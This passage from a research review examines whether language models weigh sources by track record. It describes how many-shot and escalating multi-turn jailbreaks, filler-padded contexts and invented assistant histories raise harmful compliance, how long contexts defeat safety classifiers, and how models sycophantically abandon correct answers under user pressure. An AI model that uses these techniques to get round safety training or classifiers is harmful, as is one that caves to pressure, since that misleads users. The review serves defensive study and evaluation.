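P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and n is the number of examples. The left side is large when the reply is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly further examples take effect (the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic), and K is the lower limit of the left side, however many examples are added.

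The table uses invented values, with K set to zero. The first column of percentages uses C = 8 and α = 0.5, the next uses C = 16 and α = 0.5, and the last uses C = 8 and α = 0.25.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

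Doubling C makes the model look extremely safe in an ordinary test, where the probability of the harmful reply falls to about 1 in 9 million. But an attacker needs only four times as many examples to reach any given probability of the harmful reply. Halving α doesn't change the model's behavior after one example, but it raises the number of examples needed to reach a 61% probability from 256 to 65,536.

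Like doubling C, safety training raised the curve's starting point but left its slope about the same. Anthropic's researchers found this with both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good replies). They then trained a model specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Again only the starting point moved, and longer prompts still made harmful replies more likely.

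The same kind of curve describes ordinary learning from examples. The researchers found power laws on six sets of harmless questions, which tested things like logic, trivia and common sense. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) also fits power laws to the errors of video models, and in one case the error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled.

This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism as in-context learning, though different processes can produce similar curves. If the mechanism is the same, it may be hard to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. In the Claude 2.0 family, the attack needed fewer harmful examples to succeed equally often on larger models, so the weakness could grow with model size.

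### Working out which character to play

The Bayesian account of in-context learning could explain why training moved the starting point and not the slope. In this account, a model has learned many tasks and characters from its training text, and it uses the prompt to infer which one to continue. Each example multiplies the odds on a character by how much more likely the example is under that character than under the alternatives.

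Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant in the text complies with any request. Suppose also that each harmful reply in the prompt is three times as likely to come from that assistant as from a careful one. After n examples, the odds are 3^n to 10,000. The probability that the assistant is the compliant one is then 2% after five examples, 40% after eight and 98% after twelve.

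If safety training cut the model's initial odds of adopting that character to 1 in 100 million, it would delay the changeover by only eight or nine examples, because each example would raise the odds by the same factor as before.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found signs of this in a real model when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. According to their fitted curves, training lowered the initial probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought that behavior back.

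Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. Their curves don't prove that models reason this way. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula and three rivals fitted about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used tiny models trained on artificial data.

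Real models also change more slowly than the example above suggests. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) got a better fit in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. If the evidence grew with the square root of that number, the model in the example would reach even odds after about 70 examples instead of between eight and nine. With the lower initial odds, it would need about 281, the same fourfold increase as in the power-law table.

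The formula was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of answers from characters such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The model's answers changed little at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior on data not used to fit it, and it could also predict roughly where the sudden change would come. A model that resists for fifty turns and then abruptly gives in may only have become more confident about which character it is playing, though an observer might think it had been persuaded.

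### Trust-like behavior without a source

The same process could produce what looks like trust in a reliable peer. In BenchForm's Trust protocol, for example, the model's recorded answer matches its peers' answer in every earlier round of a quiz. The model could treat these rounds as a transcript of someone who always agrees with the group.

Suppose the model initially gives a 5% chance that the transcript shows a habitual follower, and that someone answering independently would agree with the group in 70% of rounds. After five rounds of agreement, the chance of a habitual follower rises to 24%, and after ten it reaches 65%. The model would therefore become more inclined to agree with its peers as their record grew, whether or not the answers they agreed on had been right, and without estimating how accurate the peers were.

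The KAIROS results fit this reasonably well, since more past agreement with peers changed the model's answers but not its confidence.

But on the Bayesian account, a long run of harmless replies should barely affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. A careful assistant helps with recipes and spreadsheets just as a reckless one does, so even a hundred such replies are little evidence of which character the model should continue. Harmless examples could still make compliance more likely if the model learns only that every question in the text gets an answer.

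Anthropic's results suggest that models drew finer distinctions than that. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from a wide range of other harmful topics did. The broad set is evidence of an assistant that will do anything, not just one that discriminates.

### Content, number and length

A prompt with more examples is also longer, so the power law alone cannot show whether the number of examples or the prompt's length matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling a fixed context of about 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then measured how often models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families complied with 50 clearly harmful requests.

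Compliance depended mainly on context length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. The number of pairs within a given length mattered much less.

They then changed the content. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. Repeating a single harmless pair also worked, as did ordinary prose and meaningless filler text. Meaningless text gives a model no reason to trust its source, so trust earned through good conduct cannot explain the effect, at least in these tests.

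The results also don't follow the smooth curve that Anthropic found. Compliance often rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the context grew, and rose again near the end. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a mixture of topics either. They suggest this difference may be due to their use of public data, since the models may already have seen similar material in training.

These results do not show that filler alone can break a model's safety training, because the main experiments opened with an instruction designed to get around that training. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The sharp rise also came at about the longest context these models support, where they may have been working badly, so a model with a million-token window might behave normally at 131,000 tokens.

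One comparison hints that training plays a role. Before Llama 3.1 8B was trained as an assistant, harmful examples made it more likely to comply and harmless ones did not, as the Bayesian account predicts. After that training, it was less vulnerable to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models develop a general tendency to respond whatever the content. That would be the cruder pattern, but one small model is weak evidence for it.

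### Longer contexts do not always lower refusals

Later tests show that context length affects different models in opposite ways. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tool-use tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell by at least half. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length tested.

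Long contexts also made the agents less competent, so a lower refusal rate didn't necessarily mean more harm. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score had dropped to zero even on harmless tasks. If an agent neither refuses a harmful task nor completes it, its failure to refuse is little evidence that it has come to trust the user.

Separate safety classifiers, which check text for harmful content, have a related problem with long prompts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 of them on unsafe passages surrounded by growing amounts of harmless filler. WildGuard 7B caught 86% of the unsafe cases in the shortest prompts but only 0.09% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B's detection rate fell less, from 84% to 69%.

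Part of this loss came from dilution, since the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the text, and part came from length itself. If the filler had been a user's polite conversation, a reader could easily have mistaken the loss for trust built up by the user's good behavior.

### Defenses and newer models

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined two defenses and flattened the slope, which earlier training had not changed. The first defense removes from user input the markers that label turns as the user's or the assistant's, so that a pasted dialogue no longer looks like the model's own earlier conduct. The second trains the model on many-shot attacks followed by proper replies, including attacks that use imitation markers. Nina Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study.

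They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. After the original model saw 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, two AI judges rated only 3% and 4% of its replies as appropriate. After the training, the figures were 97% and 100%. On one set of harmful questions, the figures rose from about 55% to 98%. The trained model still learned a new task from examples as well as before, which is encouraging given the worry that any fix would damage this ability.

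Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the earlier work failed because of the imitation markers in the training data. If they are right, the model did learn something about sources, which is that it should not treat a dialogue supplied by a user as a guide to its own behavior. However, they tested only up to 48 examples in a context of 8,192 tokens, and they estimated that about 256 examples might still break the trained model on one set of questions.

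Adding text to the prompt can also help. For an attack with 205 example dialogues, Anthropic's researchers cut the success rate from 61% to 54% by putting examples of refusals at the start, and to 2% by putting written warnings before and after the user's text. If only the number of examples mattered, we would not expect two short warnings to outweigh 205 dialogues.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead add one example of a refusal at the end, and report that this greatly reduces the attack's success. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack without a defense succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 10.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

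Chen and colleagues also examined the internal representations of two small models. As the number of harmful examples grew from one to sixteen, the representation of the same harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful questions to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. Their mathematics relies on an approximation, but the measured shift suggests that the examples changed how the models classified the request. It can be explained without assuming that the models formed a more favorable view of the person asking.

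This appears to be the newest published test of the standard attack, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published the power-law curve for a model released in 2026. But the general weakness remains. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that patterns of examples can bypass GPT-5.4's safety training.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model's tendency to continue a reply it has already begun, whether that reply is a refusal or harmful help. The paper finds that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a refusal, and that the rest follows from this tendency. It proposes training models to change course partway through a harmful reply.

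### Why models treat two sources differently

Pattern continuation is a weaker explanation when a model treats two sources in the same prompt differently. The length of the context, the number of examples and the model's own past behavior are the same for both sources, so they cannot explain the difference.

Models do sometimes distinguish between sources by their track records. The larger models that Zhou and colleagues tested usually identified the reliable peer from the history. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, models judged the same river forecast more likely when the forecaster with the better record endorsed it. This difference would not appear if models simply agreed with whoever spoke.

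A defender of the pattern view could correctly reply that "this forecaster's predictions come true" is a pattern too, and the Bayesian account allows for it. But a model that learns which forecaster's predictions come true, and uses that to judge that forecaster's next prediction, is doing what anyone would want from trust based on a track record, so the disagreement is then mostly about the word "trust".

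The pattern view is more useful for explaining the influence that all sources share. The two small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards a predictor's answer even when told that the predictor did no better than guessing, so seeing an answer named may be enough to make a model favor it. The three Qwen models that barely changed their choices when the experimenters swapped two sources' histories may likewise have been responding mostly to something other than the record, even though they could identify which source had done better.

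## Whether harmless early turns cause later compliance in escalating conversations

A model that complies near the end of an escalating conversation may have trusted the user too much because of the harmless early turns, even though anyone can send such turns. It may instead have made too little use of the conversation and missed where it was heading, or it may have continued its own run of helpful replies. A long conversation also gives an attacker more attempts and a chance to learn from each reply, which would help even if the model's trust in the user never changed.

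### How often the attacks succeed

Attacks spread over a conversation usually succeed more often than single requests. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Across the models, single requests got past safety training between 2% and 65% of the time, and conversations between 8% and 88%. The success rate was higher for conversations than for single requests with Claude Opus 4.5 (11% versus 2%), GPT-5.4 (25% versus 3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73% versus 18%). It was lower for conversations with three Amazon models, by 35 percentage points for one of them.

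Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They call their analysis comparative rather than causal. The conversational attacker could adapt to the model's replies, so the two kinds of test differ in much more than whether the user began politely. Results also depended heavily on the model's settings, and conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 45 percentage points less often with reasoning switched on.

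The average advantage of conversations over single messages can also come mostly from one kind of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark in which attackers try to get AI agents to make forbidden payments, one family of attacks worked once in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 times in 2,183 conversations. The other five families together worked 9 times in about 34,000 single messages and 18 times in about 33,000 conversations. If a few turns of conversation made agents more trusting in general, more than one family should have benefited.

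### Trust in the user

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared automated attacks that worked with ones that failed and found that the successful ones tended to open harmlessly. This comparison cannot show that the harmless turns caused the later compliance by building trust. Some of the failed attacks stayed harmless for too long, which also counts against that explanation.

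One problem is that a calm opening may be partly a result of the model's cooperation, since the attacker writes each message after seeing the model's last reply. Another is that attackers have different goals, and some are both harder to achieve and harder to approach innocently.

Harmless openings can be more common in successful attacks than in failed ones even when they don't help. In an invented example where the opening has no effect, 1,000 attackers want something fairly mild, which the model grants 60% of the time, and 90% of them open harmlessly. Another 1,000 want something extreme, which it grants 5% of the time, and half of them open harmlessly. Harmless openings would then appear in 87% of the successes and 62% of the failures. Someone who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the openings helped.

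Testing whether a harmless opening makes a model more likely to comply requires sending the same final request with and without it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this with nine models and 60 requests. In each request, the user asked the model to name the real institution that it thought most deserved a particular criticism. In one condition, the model received only that request. In another, it first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In a third, the user first made a more extreme version of the request, which the model nearly always declined. The table shows how often the models complied with the final request.

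| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a more extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
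| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, from 26% to 8% on average. If one harmless turn earned trust, we would expect compliance to rise instead.

In the last column, all nine models complied more often with a user who had just made an extreme request than with one who had asked an innocent question, although the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to mean much. This result is even harder to explain by trust, because a model that based its trust on the user's earlier conduct should have complied less after the extreme request. Jordan found that in every model, an extreme request on an unrelated topic raised compliance less than one on the same topic, so the user's retreat to a smaller request seems to have mattered.

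However, these requests were mild: a model that declines to name the worst institution of some kind is avoiding an unfair opinion rather than preventing serious harm. The factual question beforehand may simply have primed it to answer more factually. One harmless turn is also a very short record. Trust might still build up over ten or twenty turns, or affect more dangerous requests differently.

An earlier request that resembles the final one can raise compliance. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. Average compliance was 47% when the request came alone and 83% when it followed an easier request of the same kind that the model had granted. By contrast, an earlier harmless question lowered the same models' average compliance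 from 30% to 5% in Jordan's experiment.

The two studies used different requests and scoring, so their results are not directly comparable. But the user had done nothing wrong before the final request in Jordan's experiment, while the user in the other study arguably had. If trust in the user were the main cause, compliance should have been higher in Jordan's experiment, and it was lower. Whether the model has already done something similar seems to matter more.

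None of these experiments ran the cleanest test of trust, which would keep the whole earlier conversation and change only who is asking. Just before the final request, the application could tell the model that a different user had taken over. Any trust the first user had earned should then no longer count.

### Consistency with the model's own replies

Every harmless user message in a real conversation also adds a helpful reply from the model. An experimenter can separate their effects by keeping the user's messages the same and changing only the replies.

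In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with cybersecurity questions from a public forum. They gave eight models 50 ambiguous requests that could help either a defender or an attacker. Before each request, they placed an invented history in which the assistant had either agreed to or refused the same request. The models complied 57.8% of the time after invented refusals, 75.3% with no history, and 81.0% after invented acceptances.

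The user had asked for the same thing in both histories, so the models' apparent past conduct can explain the 23-point gap in compliance, but trust in the user cannot. Most of the gap came from the refusals, which lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while the acceptances raised it by less than 6. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set, the effect of the refusals held up, but the effect of the acceptances was less stable. Consistency with past conduct seems to strengthen refusal more than compliance.

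Some of the effect appeared even when the earlier task was unrelated to the request. On a set of 20 requests, the models complied 42% of the time after refusals, 68% after the invented assistant had agreed to an unrelated task, and 77% after it had agreed to a related one. The refusals had lowered the 42% figure, so the rise to 68% doesn't show that unrelated help makes a model more compliant than it would be with no history.

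Consistency could also explain why the order of messages can matter. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models on three kinds of conversation with the same number of turns in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn attacks that includes some new experiments. On average, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time when the questions became steadily more objectionable, 60% when they covered a similar range in random order, and 77% when they all stayed mild.

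If a model judged users by adding up their past conduct, it should respond similarly to the ordered and random conversations, because the user asks similar questions in both. The difference in responses makes more sense if each reply makes the next one a smaller step, or if a random order leads to an early refusal that the model then sticks to.

The average gap of 29 points between ordered and random overstates how general the effect is, because two versions of the Vicuna model account for much of it. Random order cut the success rate from 96% to 24% on one and from 100% to 28% on the other. The average gap on the remaining five models was 12 points, and one of them showed no gap.

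The mild conversations are the best evidence in this experiment for the trust view. They did as well as steady escalation on both Vicuna models, and by Li and colleagues' measure they raised the success rate on every model by 22 to 96 points. Llama 3 was more typical of the sturdier models, with a success rate of 82% under steady escalation and 46% with mild questions only. But the mild questions were only low in malice, not harmless, and the model's own answers accumulated along with them. The models are also old enough that the high success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

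### Intent that no single message shows

A user can make a harmful request through a series of messages that each look harmless. Li and colleagues argue that the intent behind such attacks is often clearest from the whole conversation, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time can miss it.

If this is what happens, the model has made too little use of the user's record. Someone who remembered the whole conversation and thought about where it was going would become more suspicious. But the model's behavior looks the same whether it failed to connect the messages or connected them and trusted the user anyway.

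*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers some evidence from models' internal representations of the harmful replies that an escalating conversation produces. By the end of the full conversation, these representations were closer to those of harmless text than to those of harmful text. When the model was given only the last message, the representations formed a separate group. The earlier text had evidently changed what the models classified as harmful, as in the many-shot tests. That could happen without the models forming a better opinion of the user.

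Separate turns are not always necessary either. *M2S* found that human-written attacks often worked as well or better when all their messages were combined into one. Trust that grows from turn to turn therefore probably explains little of these attacks' success, although a model could still infer something about the user from a single long message.

A test can rule out hidden intent by making the final request complete and explicit on its own. If a harmless history still raised compliance, something else would have to be the cause. Jordan's final requests were complete and explicit, and harmless history lowered compliance.

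In another part of their study, Yang and colleagues broke cybersecurity tasks into steps while keeping the original request in view. Compliance fell from 74% with the direct request to 57% with the steps. It fell even for plainly benign requests, from 199 out of 200 to 180 out of 200. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, became more compliant. The final message also differed from the direct request, so the history may not have caused the whole change.

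Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that still complied, which suggests that the models had taken the history into account. Recent models can evidently refuse a request because of the earlier conversation when its purpose is apparent. Refusing benign requests more often is also a mistake, and an experiment that tests only for over-trust would miss it.

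### More attempts, and feedback for the attacker

An attacker who sends ten messages may have ten chances to succeed. If each message independently had a 5% chance of working, at least one would work about 40% of the time, even if the model treated the tenth message exactly as it treated the first.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that evaluators who count an N-turn attack as successful when any turn works should compare it with N single-request attempts. Otherwise, they should count only the last turn. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that success rates for one attempt, for repeated attempts and for conversations measure different things. Comparing one conversation with one request will make the conversation look more persuasive than it is.

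The number of attempts matters for some attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published conversational attack methods on four models. They first allowed each method up to 50 exchanges with the model, then at most ten with no fresh starts. One method's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, while another's changed by no more than about five on any model. On GPT-5, the average across the five methods fell from 54% to 37%.

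Scoring made at least as much difference. When Zhang and colleagues kept the limit and required three AI judges to agree that an attack had worked, the average on GPT-5 fell to 15%. Much of these attacks' apparent success against GPT-5 therefore came from extra attempts and lenient scoring. Even with the limit, the attacker had up to ten exchanges, so a fair comparison would still be with several single requests.

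Li and colleagues' results seem at first to count strongly against this explanation. On four models, repeating a refused request with minor changes raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points. For GPT-4o, the success rate was 12% with a single request, 18% with repetition and 71% with escalation.

But the repeated requests were all in one conversation, so the model could see its own earlier refusals. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that those refusals would have made it less compliant. Ten separate conversations would better test whether extra attempts alone are enough to get compliance. If each had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, about the rate escalation achieved on GPT-4o. The real figure would be lower because a model refuses some requests every time, but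 the calculation shows how much the choice of comparison can change the conclusion.

An attacker can also learn from the model's replies what is working. Many automated attackers use a second model to score each reply and then revise the next message. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that rewrites the target model's replies so that they keep their meaning but mislead the attacker's scoring. On GPT-4o, it reduced the success of all five conversational attacks tested. For one of them, altering only the first reply reduced success substantially.

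The defense altered the replies but left the user's opening messages just as polite, so it is hard to see why it would weaken the attack much if the harmless opening caused most of the compliance. It would weaken the attack a lot if the attacker depends on accurate feedback about how the attack is going. However, an attacker could use that feedback to learn what makes a model trusting, so feedback and trust could both contribute. The target model may also have read the altered replies in later turns, in which case the defense changed more than the feedback. The defense also weakened two single-request attacks, so feedback helps attackers outside conversations too.

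To isolate the effect of the conversation history, an experimenter would compare a multi-turn attacker with a single-request attacker who gets the same number of attempts and the same information after each one, but starts a new conversation each time. Any advantage the multi-turn attacker still had would have to come from the history.

### A longer context

Tests with filler text showed that a longer context alone makes some models more compliant and others less so. To control for this, a study can put unrelated text of the same length as the early turns before a single request.

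Length cannot fully explain these results. Li and colleagues' three kinds of conversation had the same number of turns but very different success rates. In their test with 20 requests, Yang and colleagues matched the invented histories for length, and compliance still ranged from 42% to 77%. Jordan's harmless question made the context slightly longer but lowered compliance. An ordinary ten-turn conversation is far shorter than the contexts that raised compliance most in the filler tests.

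### Changing only the harmless history

No published study appears to vary only the user's harmless history before a fixed and seriously harmful request. Jordan's study comes closest, because its final request always has the same wording and the earlier question is harmless. But it has only one harmless turn, always on the same topic as the request, and including that turn also adds a reply from the model.

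He et al. removed earlier exchanges from attacks one at a time and resent the final message. Each removal took away the user's good behavior, but also the model's reply and any information the final message relied on. Meincke et al. kept the final request fixed, but the request before it was also objectionable. Yang et al. varied the assistant's conduct more carefully than the others here, but the user's conduct hardly changed in their conversation histories.

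## Whether models weigh a claim by the reliability of whoever makes it

A basic sycophancy test measures how much a model is swayed by a source it knows nothing about, so it can't show how much more a good track record would sway it. Some recent studies come closer to testing this by keeping the claim the same and changing who makes it, or by adding a sentence about how often the source has been right. They show whether models give more weight to more reliable sources when they don't have to infer that reliability from past cases.

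### Users, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues see factual sycophancy as one failure of what they call in-context updating, a generally useful process in which a model revises its answer because of new information in its context. On this view, a sycophantic model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

To test this, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the source of that sentence. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

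Experts, textbooks and lookup tools influenced the models far more than the user did, which suggests that sycophancy wasn't the main reason models changed their answers. The user still had more influence than an uncredentialed third party, such as a friend. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the credible source more often. A user's report of a tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. This is a weakness, because anyone can claim that a tool returned something.

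The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Most of these questions have ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing. With ten options, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds on the endorsed answer by 2.25, 9 and 81 at the three accuracy levels. Shapira and colleagues don't compare the models' responses with Bayes' rule, so their result shows that a source's influence rises with its stated accuracy, as it should, but not whether it rises by the right amount.

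In another test, the models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. So the prospect of the user's approval seems to explain little of the effect. Training could still have rewarded agreement often enough to create a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

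### Too much trust in bad sources

Guo and colleagues measured how far a prediction shifts a model's answer when the model is told how reliable the predictor is. They told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, that a predictor was right a given percentage of the time and had picked a particular option on a four-choice question. They sampled each model's answer hundreds of times to estimate the shift in the log-odds of that option. The table compares the average shifts with those given by Bayes' rule.

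| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |

A predictor with chance accuracy should have no influence, yet it raised how often Qwen chose the predicted option from 49% to 85%. When a predictor is never right, the models should rule out the option it predicts, but both became more likely to choose it.

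The models also distinguished far too little between good and bad predictors. Raising a predictor's accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, which makes an endorsement 361 times as strong. It added 1.46 in Qwen (about 4.3 times as strong) and 0.40 in Gemma (about 1.5 times as strong).

These two errors can hide each other. Qwen's response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right, so testing only that predictor would have revealed no problem. Gemma trusted that predictor too little and the bad ones too much.

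Verbal descriptions made more difference than percentages. Gemma's average shift was 3.42 when the hint came from a professor, 2.08 when it came from the user's dog and 0.44 when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Qwen's pattern was similar. Both models also moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer, so they can treat a hint as evidence against an option. But they didn't treat an endorsement from a predictor that is usually wrong as evidence against the option it endorsed.

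The larger models that Shapira and colleagues tested may well handle the percentages better. But Guo and colleagues also show how training could create misplaced trust. They trained a tiny artificial model to follow hints, giving it the same reward whether the hint came from an informative source or an uninformative one. The model came to trust the informative source more, but its answers also moved substantially towards those of the uninformative source.

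### Less sycophancy, less updating

A developer could reduce sycophancy by making a model less willing to change its answers, but the model might then ignore good advice too. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggested answer was right. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

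Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it also barely distinguished between the credible source and the user. Its odds of adopting an answer were only about 1.4 times as high when the answer came from the credible source, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet. The right overall rate of adopting answers depends on how sure the model was and how reliable the source is, so neither model's rate is right or wrong in itself.

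Instructions not to be sycophantic had the same side effect. They mentioned only the user, but the models became less willing to follow both the user and credible sources, and the two declines were closely correlated.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by removing some of their weights. They did this in four steps:

1. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user's unsupported opinion.
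2. They estimated how much less likely those replies would become if each weight were zero.
3. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions.

After pruning, Llama gave in to the same kinds of user pressure on new questions 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The pruned models kept most of their general abilities and could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

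The pruned models also responded less to credible sources, even though no credible source appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The table shows the log-odds shift towards the claimed answer before and after pruning.

| Model and source | Correct claim, model initially wrong | Wrong claim, model initially right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 5.59 → 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, credible source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
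| Qwen2.5 7B, user | 19.06 → 13.29 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, credible source | 24.86 → 18.72 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

Llama lost about half of its response to correct claims and 35% to 40% of its response to wrong ones. Qwen did better, losing more of its response to wrong claims than to correct ones.

The original shifts were also very large. On a four-choice question, Llama's shift of 5.59 would be appropriate for a source that is right 98.9% of the time, but the user had only stated an opinion. Qwen's shift of 16.37 would be appropriate for a source that makes one mistake in about 4 million answers. Small models often give extreme probabilities, though, so these figures probably overstate how much either model trusted the user.

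When Shapira and colleagues chose the weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were also in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%. So the two behaviors share some weights but far from all, and it may be possible to reduce one without harming the other.

### What pretraining and later training contribute

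Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by comparing 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The stages ran from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning on example replies and preference training to the final release.

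Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources in much the same order as the released models, with a professor above a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training made models discount the unreliable stranger's claims slightly, and in some model families it greatly increased the influence of the professor and the user.

Much of this influence didn't depend on anyone making a claim. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which option is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention. A bare mention may explain some of the influence that Guo and colleagues measured at 0% and 25% accuracy.

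When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

The same claim also had far more effect as a reply than as part of the question. The later versions adopted a wrong answer 12–52% of the time when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and 61–100% of the time when the user said it after the model had answered. OLMo 2 changed even its most firmly held answers every time. The user was equally reliable in both cases, so reliability can't explain the difference.

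Yao and colleagues also found that later training made models hold their answers more firmly. A claim can then influence a model just as much but change its answer less often. This may partly explain why Opus 5 changed its answer so rarely in the comparison with Sonnet, which counted only changed answers. Yao and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and read their answers from a single word position, so models that reason first may behave differently.

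### Real news outlets

The prompts in these experiments state why a source deserves trust. A real search result may give only the name of a website, so the model has to judge the site's reliability from what it learned in training.

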